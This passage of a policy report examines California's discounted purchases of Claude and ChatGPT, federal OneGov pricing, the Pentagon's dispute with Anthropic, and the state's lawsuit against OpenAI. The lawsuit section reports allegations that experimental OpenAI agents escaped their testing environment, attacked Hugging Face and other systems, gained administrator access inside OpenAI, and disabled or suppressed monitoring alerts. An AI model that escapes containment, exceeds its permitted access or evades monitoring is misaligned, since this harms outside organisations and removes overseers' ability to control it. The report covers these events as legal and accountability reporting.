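- The Department of Motor Vehicles uses Claude to improve customer service and shorten waiting times.
- The Department of Health Care Services uses it in internal work that supports Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The department is the largest Medicaid agency in the country.
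- CDT and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services use two Anthropic products, Claude Security and Claude Code, to scan the state's software for flaws, decide which are most urgent and fix them.
- The state used Claude to help run Engaged California, an online platform on which residents discuss public policy, and to develop Poppy.

The state's tax department had also tried Claude. KQED's *A Kinder, Gentler DOGE?* reports that a contractor, SymSoft Solutions, spent ten months testing whether Claude could reduce the time staff spent on an average customer inquiry, and that the department then decided to build on the pilot.

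Most of these uses are more ambitious than the office work for which CDT designed the SITeS contracts. Another department would probably need CDT's review before copying the software-scanning project or letting staff give Claude patients' records. An office that wants Claude for drafting letters can order it much faster, but it can learn little about what to expect from the state's best-known examples.

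They also give little information about results. The governor's office describes the motor vehicles department's goals but doesn't say how long customers waited before and after it started using Claude, or whether Claude talks to customers or only helps staff. Five months after the announcement, the state does not appear to have published results for any of these projects, or the number of seats agencies have bought under the agreement. For the software project, a useful report would give the number of flaws Claude found, how many were real and how quickly staff fixed them. Waiting times would be easier to publish, although the department would need to separate Claude's effect from that of extra staff or a quiet month.

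### What a seat includes

Halving the seat fee would not halve the whole bill under Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's current plan for large organisations, because the plan also charges for usage. The seat fee covers only access to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork (an agent for office tasks). Anthropic bills every token at its standard API rates, as its *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* explains.

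The standard Enterprise seat costs $20 per month, billed annually, according to the software vendor Runbear. If California's half-price discount applies only to the seat fee, an agency pays $10 per user per month and the full price for usage.

The state's wording leaves some doubt about whether the discount covers only the seat fee or token rates as well. The governor's office ties the discount to the seat, while CDT says only that departments can buy Claude "at a 50% discount". Fox Business used similarly general wording in Nitzberg (2026), *Newsom's office touts Anthropic 'partnership,' 50% discount on Claude AI*. The most natural reading of the governor's announcement is that only the seat fee is discounted, but an agency should get a quote that lists the seat fee and token rates separately.

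Some agencies may buy seats that include usage. Anthropic no longer offers Enterprise seats of this kind in new contracts, according to its *What is the Enterprise plan?*. Its Team plan, for groups of 2 to 150 people, still includes usage. A standard Team seat costs $20 per month on an annual plan, and a premium seat with five times the usage costs $100, according to Morph, another software vendor. The state has not said which plan its agreement covers.

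### Where each discount is cheaper

OpenAI charges California agencies nothing for access and half price for usage. The table compares those terms with three readings of Anthropic's offer. It uses the light, medium and heavy users from the earlier ChatGPT example, whose monthly usage would cost $0.40, $4 and $40 at OpenAI's listed rates for GPT-6.1 Sol. The table assumes that the same work would cost the same at Anthropic's listed rates and that a Claude seat costs $10 after the discount. All amounts are per employee per month.

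| Usage at list price | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Enterprise, half-price seat only | Claude Enterprise, half-price seat and usage | Half-price Claude seat with usage included |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Light: $0.40 | $0.20 | $10.40 | $10.20 | $10 |
| Medium: $4 | $2 | $14 | $12 | $10 |
| Heavy: $40 | $20 | $50 | $30 | $10, if the seat's limit allows this much use |

If only the Claude seat is half price, ChatGPT is cheaper at every level of use. For usage worth *u* dollars at list price, ChatGPT costs *u*/2 and Claude costs 10 + *u*. The gap grows from about $10 for a light user to $30 for a heavy one. If Anthropic also halves its usage rates, the gap stays at $10, the price of the seat.

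ChatGPT's charge reaches $10 when an employee uses $20 worth of tokens at list price, five times the medium level. Above that, a flat $10 Claude seat costs less, but only if the employee stays within its usage limit. A small city on the Team plan could save money by buying Claude for the few people who use AI all day, if the California discount covers that plan.

The weakest part of this comparison is the assumption that the same work costs the same from both companies. Prices vary widely between models. Anthropic's API prices range from $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5 to $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to a price list that IntuitionLabs (2025) updated on 2 December 2026. The medium user's tokens would cost $0.20 a month on Haiku and $16 on Fable.

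A cheap Claude model can make up for the $10 seat fee only when use is high. The seat alone would cost as much as ChatGPT usage with a list price of $20. Haiku becomes cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol at about 5.6 million input tokens and 1.1 million output tokens per month, a little over half the heavy level. A heavy user would pay $12 for Haiku, including the seat, and $20 for Sol. But OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, would cost the same user $10.

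These models also differ in ability, and one may need more tokens than another to do the same job, so token prices alone don't show which product costs less to use. A department could find out by giving both products 50 of its own documents and comparing the cost per acceptable summary.

A department of 1,000 people would pay $120,000 a year for seats before anyone used Claude. Poppy, the state's own assistant, also offers Claude and costs $96,000 for the same number of users, with some usage included. A department whose staff want Claude mainly for letters and summaries might pay less through Poppy than through the half-price agreement.

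Buying fewer seats would lower the cost. If only 100 of the 1,000 employees need Claude, their seats cost $12,000 a year, plus usage. But buying too many can be expensive, because customers who buy an Enterprise plan online cannot remove seats before the year ends. Anthropic's usual minimum is 20 seats online or 50 through its sales team. The California contract may waive this minimum. If it doesn't, a water district with 12 employees would have to buy at least 20 seats. OpenAI does not require a minimum.

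Agencies that want Anthropic to run its models only in the United States pay 10% more for usage, at least under the standard terms. This setting could matter for moderate-risk and high-risk uses, for which CDT requires cloud data to stay in the country. With the surcharge, the medium user's tokens would cost $4.40 a month instead of $4.

Anthropic lets administrators set a spending limit for the whole organisation and for each person. When someone reaches a limit, their access stops until an administrator raises the limit or, for customers who receive monthly invoices, until the next billing period. Administrators can also see how many people have been locked out by a limit and how many working days they have lost. A department could use those figures to check whether it set its limits too low.

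Anthropic's offer looked better in June than it does now. A $10 Claude seat costs $5 less per user than OpenAI's standard $15 platform fee, and both companies charge full price for usage. OpenAI's nationwide offer in September reversed that advantage, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced a new California price in response. Given's aim was to get "the best possible price" for departments, so the state now has a good reason to ask Anthropic for a new price.

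### Training and technical help

Anthropic promises free workforce training, technical assistance and advice from its developers on how agencies organise their work. CDT also mentions help with deploying Claude. All this help could be worth more than the seat discount to a small department with a difficult project. For 100 employees, the discount saves $12,000 a year, which would not pay for much of a software engineer's time.

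OpenAI's support focuses more on buying the product and controlling its cost. In its September offer to governments, OpenAI listed buyer guidance, usage estimates, help setting up accounts, advice on managing spending, webinars and an expanded training programme called Government Academy. This suits its pricing because an agency that pays only for usage needs to know how much its staff will use. Anthropic's customers need similar help because they also pay for usage.

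Both companies also support government cybersecurity teams. In June Anthropic started a $15 million programme that gives state, local, tribal and territorial governments Claude credits and other help finding weaknesses in their systems, StateScoop reports. California and Texas joined first. OpenAI offers verified government bodies training and half-price access to Daybreak Blue, its product for cyber defenders.

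Neither company has said how many hours of help an agency can expect. This matters most for help from Anthropic's developers, whose time is limited. If the motor vehicles department and a rural county both ask for them in the same month, the county may have to wait. An agency choosing Claude for the support should ask for its order to specify a named contact and a number of hours.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

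While California was negotiating a discount on Claude, the Pentagon was removing it from military systems. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

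Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

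President Donald Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. He also warned the company of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the change, PBS reported. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. No American company had received this designation before, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon signed a deal with OpenAI instead.

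The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, without restrictions from Anthropic. But its legal case was that keeping Claude in its own systems or its contractors' systems was a risk to national security. The courts had to decide whether the Pentagon had enough evidence of that risk, or had used a security power to win a contract dispute.

Anthropic says the government shut it out for disagreeing. At a hearing in May, its lawyer argued that if Claude did not meet the Pentagon's needs, the Pentagon could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The lawyer also argued that the law required Hegseth to look for less drastic measures before applying a label that damages the company's reputation.

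Hegseth made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) set out in its appeal brief. The company challenged them in separate courts and got opposite results.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: the court temporarily blocks the designation | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
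| Main ruling | August: the court finds the designation unlawful | 25 September: the court upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| Appeal | The government appeals against the March ruling | 13 October: Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco criticised the Pentagon in the 43-page March ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). She concluded that the designation was meant to punish Anthropic for refusing the contract terms, not to protect national security, according to The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026).

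In April, the appeals court in Washington accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case continued, but left the other designation in place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon reviewed that designation and reaffirmed it in early June, a few weeks before California announced its deal. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Judge Neomi Rao agreed and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

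Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also says that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with the one in San Francisco.

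The request still appears to be pending as of early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to predict from. Until the court acts, the designation it upheld continues to restrict the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

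The designation doesn't prevent California's departments or local governments from buying Claude for their own work. A public university with a Pentagon research contract could order Claude through the state for its admissions office, for example, but might have to keep it out of the military project.

### Reactions to the state's choice

Given told Politico that the designation "just didn't come up" in the negotiations with Anthropic, The Next Web reports. This is surprising, because in March Newsom had ordered the state's chief information security officer to review new federal designations of this kind. The officer may not have had to review Anthropic's, which came four weeks before the order. Still, a short public explanation of why the Pentagon's concerns did not apply to state offices would have helped the counties and cities that were about to get the same offer.

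Most of the arguments for the purchase came from people involved in it. State officials stressed the price, the simpler purchasing process and the need for good tools. Newsom presented the purchase as a way of using technology "responsibly, transparently, and in service of people". StateScoop saw a practical advantage in agreements that cover many agencies, because the agencies can share what they learn and follow common rules instead of running isolated pilots.

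Much of the more sceptical coverage was about politics. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom bets California government on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI* contrasted the deal with the Trump administration's view of Anthropic as a potential security risk and its limits on the release of the company's most advanced models. PYMNTS notes that the government had recently loosened those limits, letting Anthropic restore some access to one of the models, Mythos 5. The Next Web described the agreement as a commercial win for Anthropic and part of Newsom's effort to set himself apart from Trump before an expected 2028 presidential run.

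The political benefit to Newsom is a reason to ask for evidence beyond his announcement, though it does not make Claude a bad purchase. The Pentagon's objection is a weak argument against most state uses because it arose from a dispute about weapons and surveillance, which a motor vehicles office, for example, does not need. The objection could be more relevant to a police department, which might find that Anthropic's terms prohibit some forms of surveillance the law allows. A city that opposes such surveillance might see that restriction as an advantage.

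The Next Web also called the deal the first major commercial agreement to come out of Newsom's March order on AI vendors, which overstates the order's role. The order gave officials until 28 July, a month after the governor announced the agreement, to recommend certifications, so Anthropic could not have needed to meet them to win the contract.

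## Federal discounts and the companies' prices for governments

Federal agencies had been using the same products for almost nothing for about a year before California got its half-price deals. The General Services Administration (GSA) launched OneGov in April 2025. Under this programme, GSA negotiates one discount with each technology company for the whole federal government, so agencies don't have to bargain separately. OneGov supports an executive order on consolidating federal purchases that President Trump signed that March.

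### Almost free for a year

In August 2025 OpenAI offered each federal agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1, however many people worked there. The earlier contract price was $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. GSA encouraged other AI companies to follow. Within a week Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA 2025), and other companies offered lower prices. The table shows the offers listed in GSA's online catalogue, *OneGov IT*, in August 2026.

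| Product | Introductory price | Expiry date listed in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude | $1 per user | 30 September 2026 |
| Google's Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | 30 September 2026 |
| xAI's Grok | $0.42 per department, agency or bureau | 14 March 2027 |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | 31 March 2027 |
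| Microsoft's Copilot | Free for the first year | Varies |

The price of Claude in the table is uncertain. Carahsoft, the reseller that handled the offer, described it as $1 per organisation, but the terms in GSA's catalogue were $1 per person. An agency of 10,000 people would have paid $1 under the first terms and $10,000 under the second.

The $1 offers also had limits. OpenAI gave agencies unlimited use of its advanced models for only 60 days. After that, they could buy packs of credits, according to Carahsoft, which also sold extra training and support. Anthropic's offer covered its Haiku and Sonnet models but not Opus, its largest at the time. Agencies that relied on the most capable models may therefore have paid for usage well before the introductory prices ended.

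A GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* that federal agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products by May 2026, giving about 3.4 million people access. California's agencies could not use the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers because GSA restricted them to federal buyers.

### Half price until the end of 2028

On 10 September 2026, GSA and OpenAI announced a replacement for the $1 deal. From 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028, agencies pay no platform fee and half price for usage. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that discounts for Claude and Gemini were due to end the same month, and that neither Anthropic nor Google had announced a renewal.

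The discount covers ChatGPT models in ordinary use and in environments authorised under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services. GSA says buyers can order from OpenAI, resellers or some cloud marketplaces. Each agency places and funds its own order.

OpenAI opened the offer to every state, local and tribal government in the country, which it estimates together employ about 23 million people. The offer includes ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API, according to OpenAI Academy's *OpenAI OneGov 2.0* (2026). Published accounts of California's December agreement disagree about whether it covers the API. An agency that can't get discounted API access under the state contract could ask for it under the national offer.

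The national offer is also limited. The 50% discount on OpenAI's sign-up page for governments applies to "eligible first-party usage", which probably means use of OpenAI's own service. An agency that reaches OpenAI's models through another company's cloud should check whether it still gets the discount.

Anthropic took longer to settle its new price. It first extended the $1 offer by a month, to 31 October, Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. On 27 October it announced a 40% discount on Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and its API, with no minimum spend. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) says the discount applies to direct purchases now and will reach purchases through cloud providers in the following months, but gives no end date.

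Google had moved the expiry of its $0.47 offer to 15 November but had shared no details of what would follow, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

### Anthropic's national offer and its California price

Anthropic's 40% discount also covers state, local, tribal and territorial governments. California therefore has two offers for Claude, the half-price agreement from June and the national discount from October. Some agencies may pay less under the national offer, even though its percentage discount is smaller.

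California's discount clearly applies to the seat but may not apply to usage. Wilkinson describes the national discount as 40% off usage. Anthropic applies it to the whole Enterprise product, which could include the seat fee. It also says that agencies will pay for the usage they consume, which could mean there is no seat fee. The table compares these readings, using a standard seat price of $20 and the same light, medium and heavy users as before. Amounts are per employee per month.

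| Usage at list price | Claude in California: half-price seat, full-price usage | Claude nationally: 40% off seat and usage | Claude nationally: no seat fee, 40% off usage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Light: $0.40 | $10.40 | $12.24 | $0.24 |
| Medium: $4 | $14 | $14.40 | $2.40 |
| Heavy: $40 | $50 | $36 | $24 |

If the national discount covers both seats and usage, it is cheaper than California's for an employee who uses more than $5 worth of tokens a month, a little above the medium level. If there is no seat fee, it is cheaper for everyone. If Anthropic still charges the full $20 for a seat, the national offer is cheaper only above $25 of monthly usage. If California's 50% discount covers usage as well as seats, the state's deal is cheaper than a national discount that keeps the seat fee.

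An agency can settle this by requesting a quote under each offer. CDT could get a lower price by asking Anthropic to combine the offers. For a heavy user, a half-price seat with 40% off usage would cost $34 a month, compared with $50 under the narrow reading of the June agreement. ChatGPT would still be cheaper, at $20, if the same work used the same dollar value of tokens.

The national offer also includes Claude for Government, a version that meets FedRAMP High, the programme's strictest level. Claude Enterprise is still going through authorisation at the moderate level. A California police department might care more about that difference than about the discount, although FedRAMP approval would not exempt the department from the state's rules on criminal justice data.

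### What California's ChatGPT contract adds

California does not appear to have negotiated a lower price for ChatGPT than OpenAI was already offering every other state. The table compares the terms.

| Term | National OneGov offer | California agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Platform fee | None | None |
| Discount on usage | 50% | 50% |
| Minimum order | None | None |
| End of discount | 31 December 2028 | Not announced |
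| How to order | From OpenAI, a reseller or a cloud marketplace | Form 20A, under CDT's contract |
| Most-favoured pricing | Listed by GSA | Not announced |
| Usage and savings data | OpenAI gives it to GSA | Not announced |
| Progress review | After one year | Not announced |

Newsroom America reports that the California partnership builds on OpenAI's OneGov offer, and the identical prices are consistent with that. The state adds a contract that its agencies can use. In October a California county could have asked OpenAI for the discount, but it would have needed its own agreement or a reseller's, and its lawyers would have had to check the terms. The federal agreement includes GSA's terms on AI and data protection, which GSA wrote for federal purchases. A California department also has to meet the state's terms for cloud services and AI, and CDT's contract should deal with those once for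 everybody.

For a small buyer, not having to negotiate its own contract could be worth more than the discount. A county office with 100 employees at the medium level of use would save $2,400 a year from half-price usage. At an illustrative $50 an hour, that equals 48 hours of staff time. Negotiating a software contract from scratch could easily take longer, and the county might also have to pay an outside lawyer.

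The state contract is more convenient, but agencies that use it could lose their discount sooner than under the national offer if California's discount ends before December 2028. Before ordering, they should compare the end date in CDT's contract with the national one.

### Protections on GSA's OneGov page

According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA Announces OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), GSA's summary of the OpenAI agreement lists four terms missing from its news release. One is an OpenAI Academy that offers training and guidance. The other three protect the buyer: most-favoured pricing, a requirement that OpenAI supply data on usage and savings, and a progress review after one year.

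A most-favoured pricing clause generally requires a seller to give one customer terms at least as good as those it gives comparable customers. If OpenAI later sold ChatGPT to a similar buyer at 60% off, GSA could claim the same discount. How well the clause protects a customer depends on which other customers count as comparable and whether the protected customer can find out what they pay. The summary does not specify either point, or whether the clause covers a state or county that buys under OneGov.

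The federal clause could work against California. If it counted the state as a comparable customer, OpenAI would have to give every federal agency the same discount it gave California, and so would have a strong reason to refuse if the state asked for 60% off. Such a clause protects its holder from paying more than other customers, but it can also make the seller less willing to lower prices for anyone.

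The data requirement is probably more useful day to day. CDT receives the order form for every purchase under its contract, so it can count the agencies that buy. But with no minimum order, CDT can tell very little about use from an order. A department might open 2,000 accounts and have 60 people who use ChatGPT every week. Usage data would let CDT see that and give it a basis for negotiating the next contract.

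Public accounts of California's agreement don't mention equivalents of the three protections, though the contract may include some. If the usage data is missing, CDT could ask each department for its monthly active users and token bill, which an administrator should be able to find. The state could also hold its own one-year review without OpenAI's agreement. December 2027 would be a sensible date because it would leave time to act before the national discount ends.

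### How GSA counts savings

GSA credits OneGov with saving the government about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements. Bot Mutiny points out that GSA does not explain how it calculated either figure. GSA had earlier put total savings at $1.1 billion in *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year*.

In a 2025 example of the savings, a GSA spokesperson multiplied 1,000 users by the old contract price of $191 and compared the result with $1. If GSA calculates all its AI savings this way, it is counting the discount on everything agencies received, including things they might never have bought.

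An agency with 1,000 employees might have planned to buy ChatGPT for 100 of them, at a cost of $19,100. Under the OneGov offer, it could give all 1,000 access for a total of $1. It would save $190,999 measured against the old price for 1,000 users, but its spending would fall by only $19,099. If it had planned to buy nothing, its spending would rise by $1, and the saving measured against the old price would still be $190,999.

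The extra 900 accounts may still help staff who would never have got a licence do their jobs better. The agency can weigh that benefit against the cost, but the benefit doesn't free up money for anything else.

GSA says the AI agreements expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, so the $1.4 billion total works out to $400 per employee, more than twice the old price of ChatGPT. GSA may be adding up the value of several products for the same employee, who could have access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at once, though few agencies would have paid full price for all three.

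GSA also argues that central purchasing removes duplicate work. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, told a webinar that fragmented buying limits the government's bargaining power and leaves agencies with different terms, according to FedScoop. This is an advantage, and agencies that already paid $191 per user saved money. GSA would need to publish what agencies spent on AI before and after the agreements to show how much they saved.

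Paying by usage makes the savings figures even harder to interpret. With a 50% discount, an agency "saves" a dollar against list price for each dollar it spends. If its bill rises from $10,000 to $1 million, its reported savings rise by the same amount. Anthropic estimates that its new discount will save the government $1 billion, but does not say over what period. If the discount is 40% off list price, the government would have to spend $1.5 billion on Claude usage listed at $2.5 billion to save that much.

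California could avoid this confusion by reporting what its agencies pay. A department that opens 1,000 ChatGPT accounts saves $180,000 a year in platform fees only if it would otherwise have paid for all 1,000.

### From $1 to a metered bill

Critics of the $1 offers thought the savings would be temporary. Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University who specialises in government procurement law, argued in a March 2026 paper that the low price made the deals look like a small risk while the larger costs would "arrive later". According to FedScoop's account of her argument, an agency tries a tool because it costs almost nothing, and staff then build it into their work and save projects in it. When the offer ends, the agency has to pay the new price or disrupt the work of everyone who relies on the tool. The company knows this, so the agency has less bargaining power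 than it had at the start.

Tillipman accepts that the offers may not have technically tied agencies to a product, but she describes a dependence based on habit. She said most people stay with the tool they have because it is "such a pain to migrate". Federal purchasing rules already include a warning about sellers that enter with below-cost prices. She advised agencies to secure terms early and "build the capacity to walk away".

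Taking a tool away can also create a security problem. In a Thomson Reuters study that FedScoop cites, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved. If an agency cancelled ChatGPT to save money, some staff might keep using it through personal accounts, without the data protections of the enterprise version.

The end of OpenAI's $1 offer is the best available test of this argument. The table shows the estimated cost for 1,000 users at each stage, using the listed rates for GPT-6.1 Sol and assuming the federal discount applies to them.

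| Period | Cost of ChatGPT for 1,000 users |
|---|---:|
| Earlier federal contract price | $191,000 a year |
| Introductory offer from August 2025 | $1 for a year, plus any credits |
| From October 2026, light use | $2,400 a year |
| From October 2026, medium use | $24,000 a year |
| From October 2026, heavy use | $240,000 a year |

Tillipman was right that the price would rise. An agency with medium use paid almost nothing under the discount and now pays about an eighth of the old subscription price of $191,000. OpenAI therefore did not simply wait for agencies to become dependent and then return to the earlier rate. An agency's use would have to reach nearly eight times the medium level before its bill passed the old price, which could happen if its staff ran AI agents all day.

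OpenAI could still earn a lot from the change. OpenAI says more than a million government employees had ChatGPT through its existing agreements. If a million of them used it, their employers would pay a total of $24 million a year at the medium level of use, or $240 million at the heavy level. The introductory year may therefore have been a good investment for OpenAI despite the low new price.

Agencies also had little time to consider alternatives. The old ChatGPT price ended on the last day of the federal budget year, and GSA announced the new one 20 days before that. Anthropic announced its 40% discount four days before its extended $1 offer ran out. An agency could not have trained 5,000 people on another product in four days, so it would have found the renewal hard to refuse even if the price was reasonable.

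Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected companies to show agencies their usage, the cost of computing, the overheads and what the company wanted to earn. But Bot Mutiny notes that the public documents give a percentage discount without a price per token or the list price it applies to.

The new bills are also harder to forecast. Wilkinson reports that the research firm Gartner blames vendors for not explaining clearly how they count and charge for tokens. Another firm, Forrester, warns that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. A department would learn more from talking to those users than from asking everyone to write shorter prompts.

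Showing how dependent agencies have become would require figures on how many left, cut their accounts or changed supplier after 1 October, and GSA does not appear to have published any. A rising bill could mean that staff would find it hard to switch from ChatGPT, or that they find it worth the money. The clearest sign of dependence would be an agency that kept paying for one product after finding that a rival did the same work better or for less.

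### How well no minimums, several suppliers and long terms protect agencies

GSA and the companies have some good answers to the worry about dependence. One is that agencies make no minimum commitment, so an agency can stop using ChatGPT and stop paying if it becomes too expensive. This also protects agencies from the common problem of paying for licences nobody uses. It does less to reduce reliance on the tool, because a department that leaves still has to retrain its staff and rebuild their projects. Free accounts may even increase that reliance by spreading the tool to people who would never have been given a paid seat.

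GSA also says in its catalogue's FAQ that OneGov does not create lock-in. Agencies choose their own products and must still get quotes and follow the usual competition rules, according to the May 2026 version of GSA's *OneGov IT*. Competition seems to have affected prices. Anthropic followed OpenAI in charging for usage without a minimum, though its discount was smaller.

The same catalogue shows why a second supplier is useful. It did not list Claude in May 2026, a few months after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but it listed Claude again by August. An agency that relied only on one company's models could have had problems unrelated to their price or quality.

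California is fairly well placed to change suppliers because it has contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its own assistant, Poppy, lets employees switch between several companies' models in the same window. A department would find it much easier to leave one product if it kept its instructions and reference documents in its own files and repeated a few common tasks in a second product each year.

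Longer agreements are another protection. MeriTalk reports that GSA officials said they were trying to prevent temporary deals from becoming part of agencies' systems, partly by making some last 18 months instead of a year. OpenAI's 27-month agreement is longer still and gives agencies time to plan.

The agreement fixes the discount as a percentage, however, so agencies would still pay more if OpenAI raised its list prices. A long term also only postpones renewal. For every government that uses it, the national offer ends on 31 December 2028, halfway through California's budget year.

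California's agencies never had a year of service for $1, at least not under OneGov. They will pay for each token from the start, so they should find out early whether ChatGPT is worth its cost. They still have no price for 2029. CDT has the best chance of getting one now, while few departments depend on ChatGPT and Anthropic is competing for the same work. It could reasonably ask for a cap on list-price increases and six months' notice of any new rate.

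## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 on behalf of the people of California, fifteen days before CDT finalised its contract with the company. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the attack on Hugging Face, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

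California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. It also lists "Does 1-100", placeholders for people or companies the state may identify later. Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and that its unsafe development of AI models is a public nuisance.

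### From the attack to the lawsuit

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general announced a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In California, Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena.

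In 2025, Bonta was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring, and he signed a binding agreement with the company that required security commitments, according to a Politico report cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). One commitment was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. This gave Bonta a reason to watch OpenAI more closely than its rivals.

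### What Bonta alleges

Bonta makes his allegations "based on information and belief", which means the state believes them but does not claim direct knowledge of every fact. The court has not yet tested them.

His main allegation is that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He writes in the complaint that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while experimenting with and training them. There can be a good reason to do this, because a company cannot find out what a model is capable of if the model refuses every dangerous request. But the barriers around the model are much more important when it lacks these safeguards.

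Bonta alleges that those barriers failed and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe AI risks, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

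In the complaint, Bonta says that besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to databases of code, informational websites and foreign government databases of health information. He says they also obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

Bonta writes that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. Eighty attacks on outside organisations would be alarming, but some incidents may have involved agents that broke a rule without reaching anyone else's systems. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to provide the detailed information that could settle this.

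He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. OpenAI has disclosed some problems itself. In early October, Boone writes, it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That finding makes OpenAI's earlier assurances look too strong.

The last main allegation is obstruction, though it is not one of the suit's two legal claims. According to the complaint, as quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI could have published a lot about the attack and still withheld the internal records Bonta wanted. The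 suit gives Bonta another way to get those records, because each side in a civil case can demand evidence from the other.

### What the state has to prove

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state can win by proving any one of these.

To show a fraudulent practice, Bonta has to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that any customer believed them and lost money. This could be his simplest claim to prove if OpenAI promised specific monitoring that it did not have. It would be harder if the promises were vague, because OpenAI could argue that nobody would take a general commitment to safety as a statement of fact.

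The test for an unfair practice is looser. Courts have defined it in several ways, one of which weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. OpenAI could argue that testing dangerous abilities before release protects the public. Bonta could accept this and still argue that the tests needed better barriers and monitoring.

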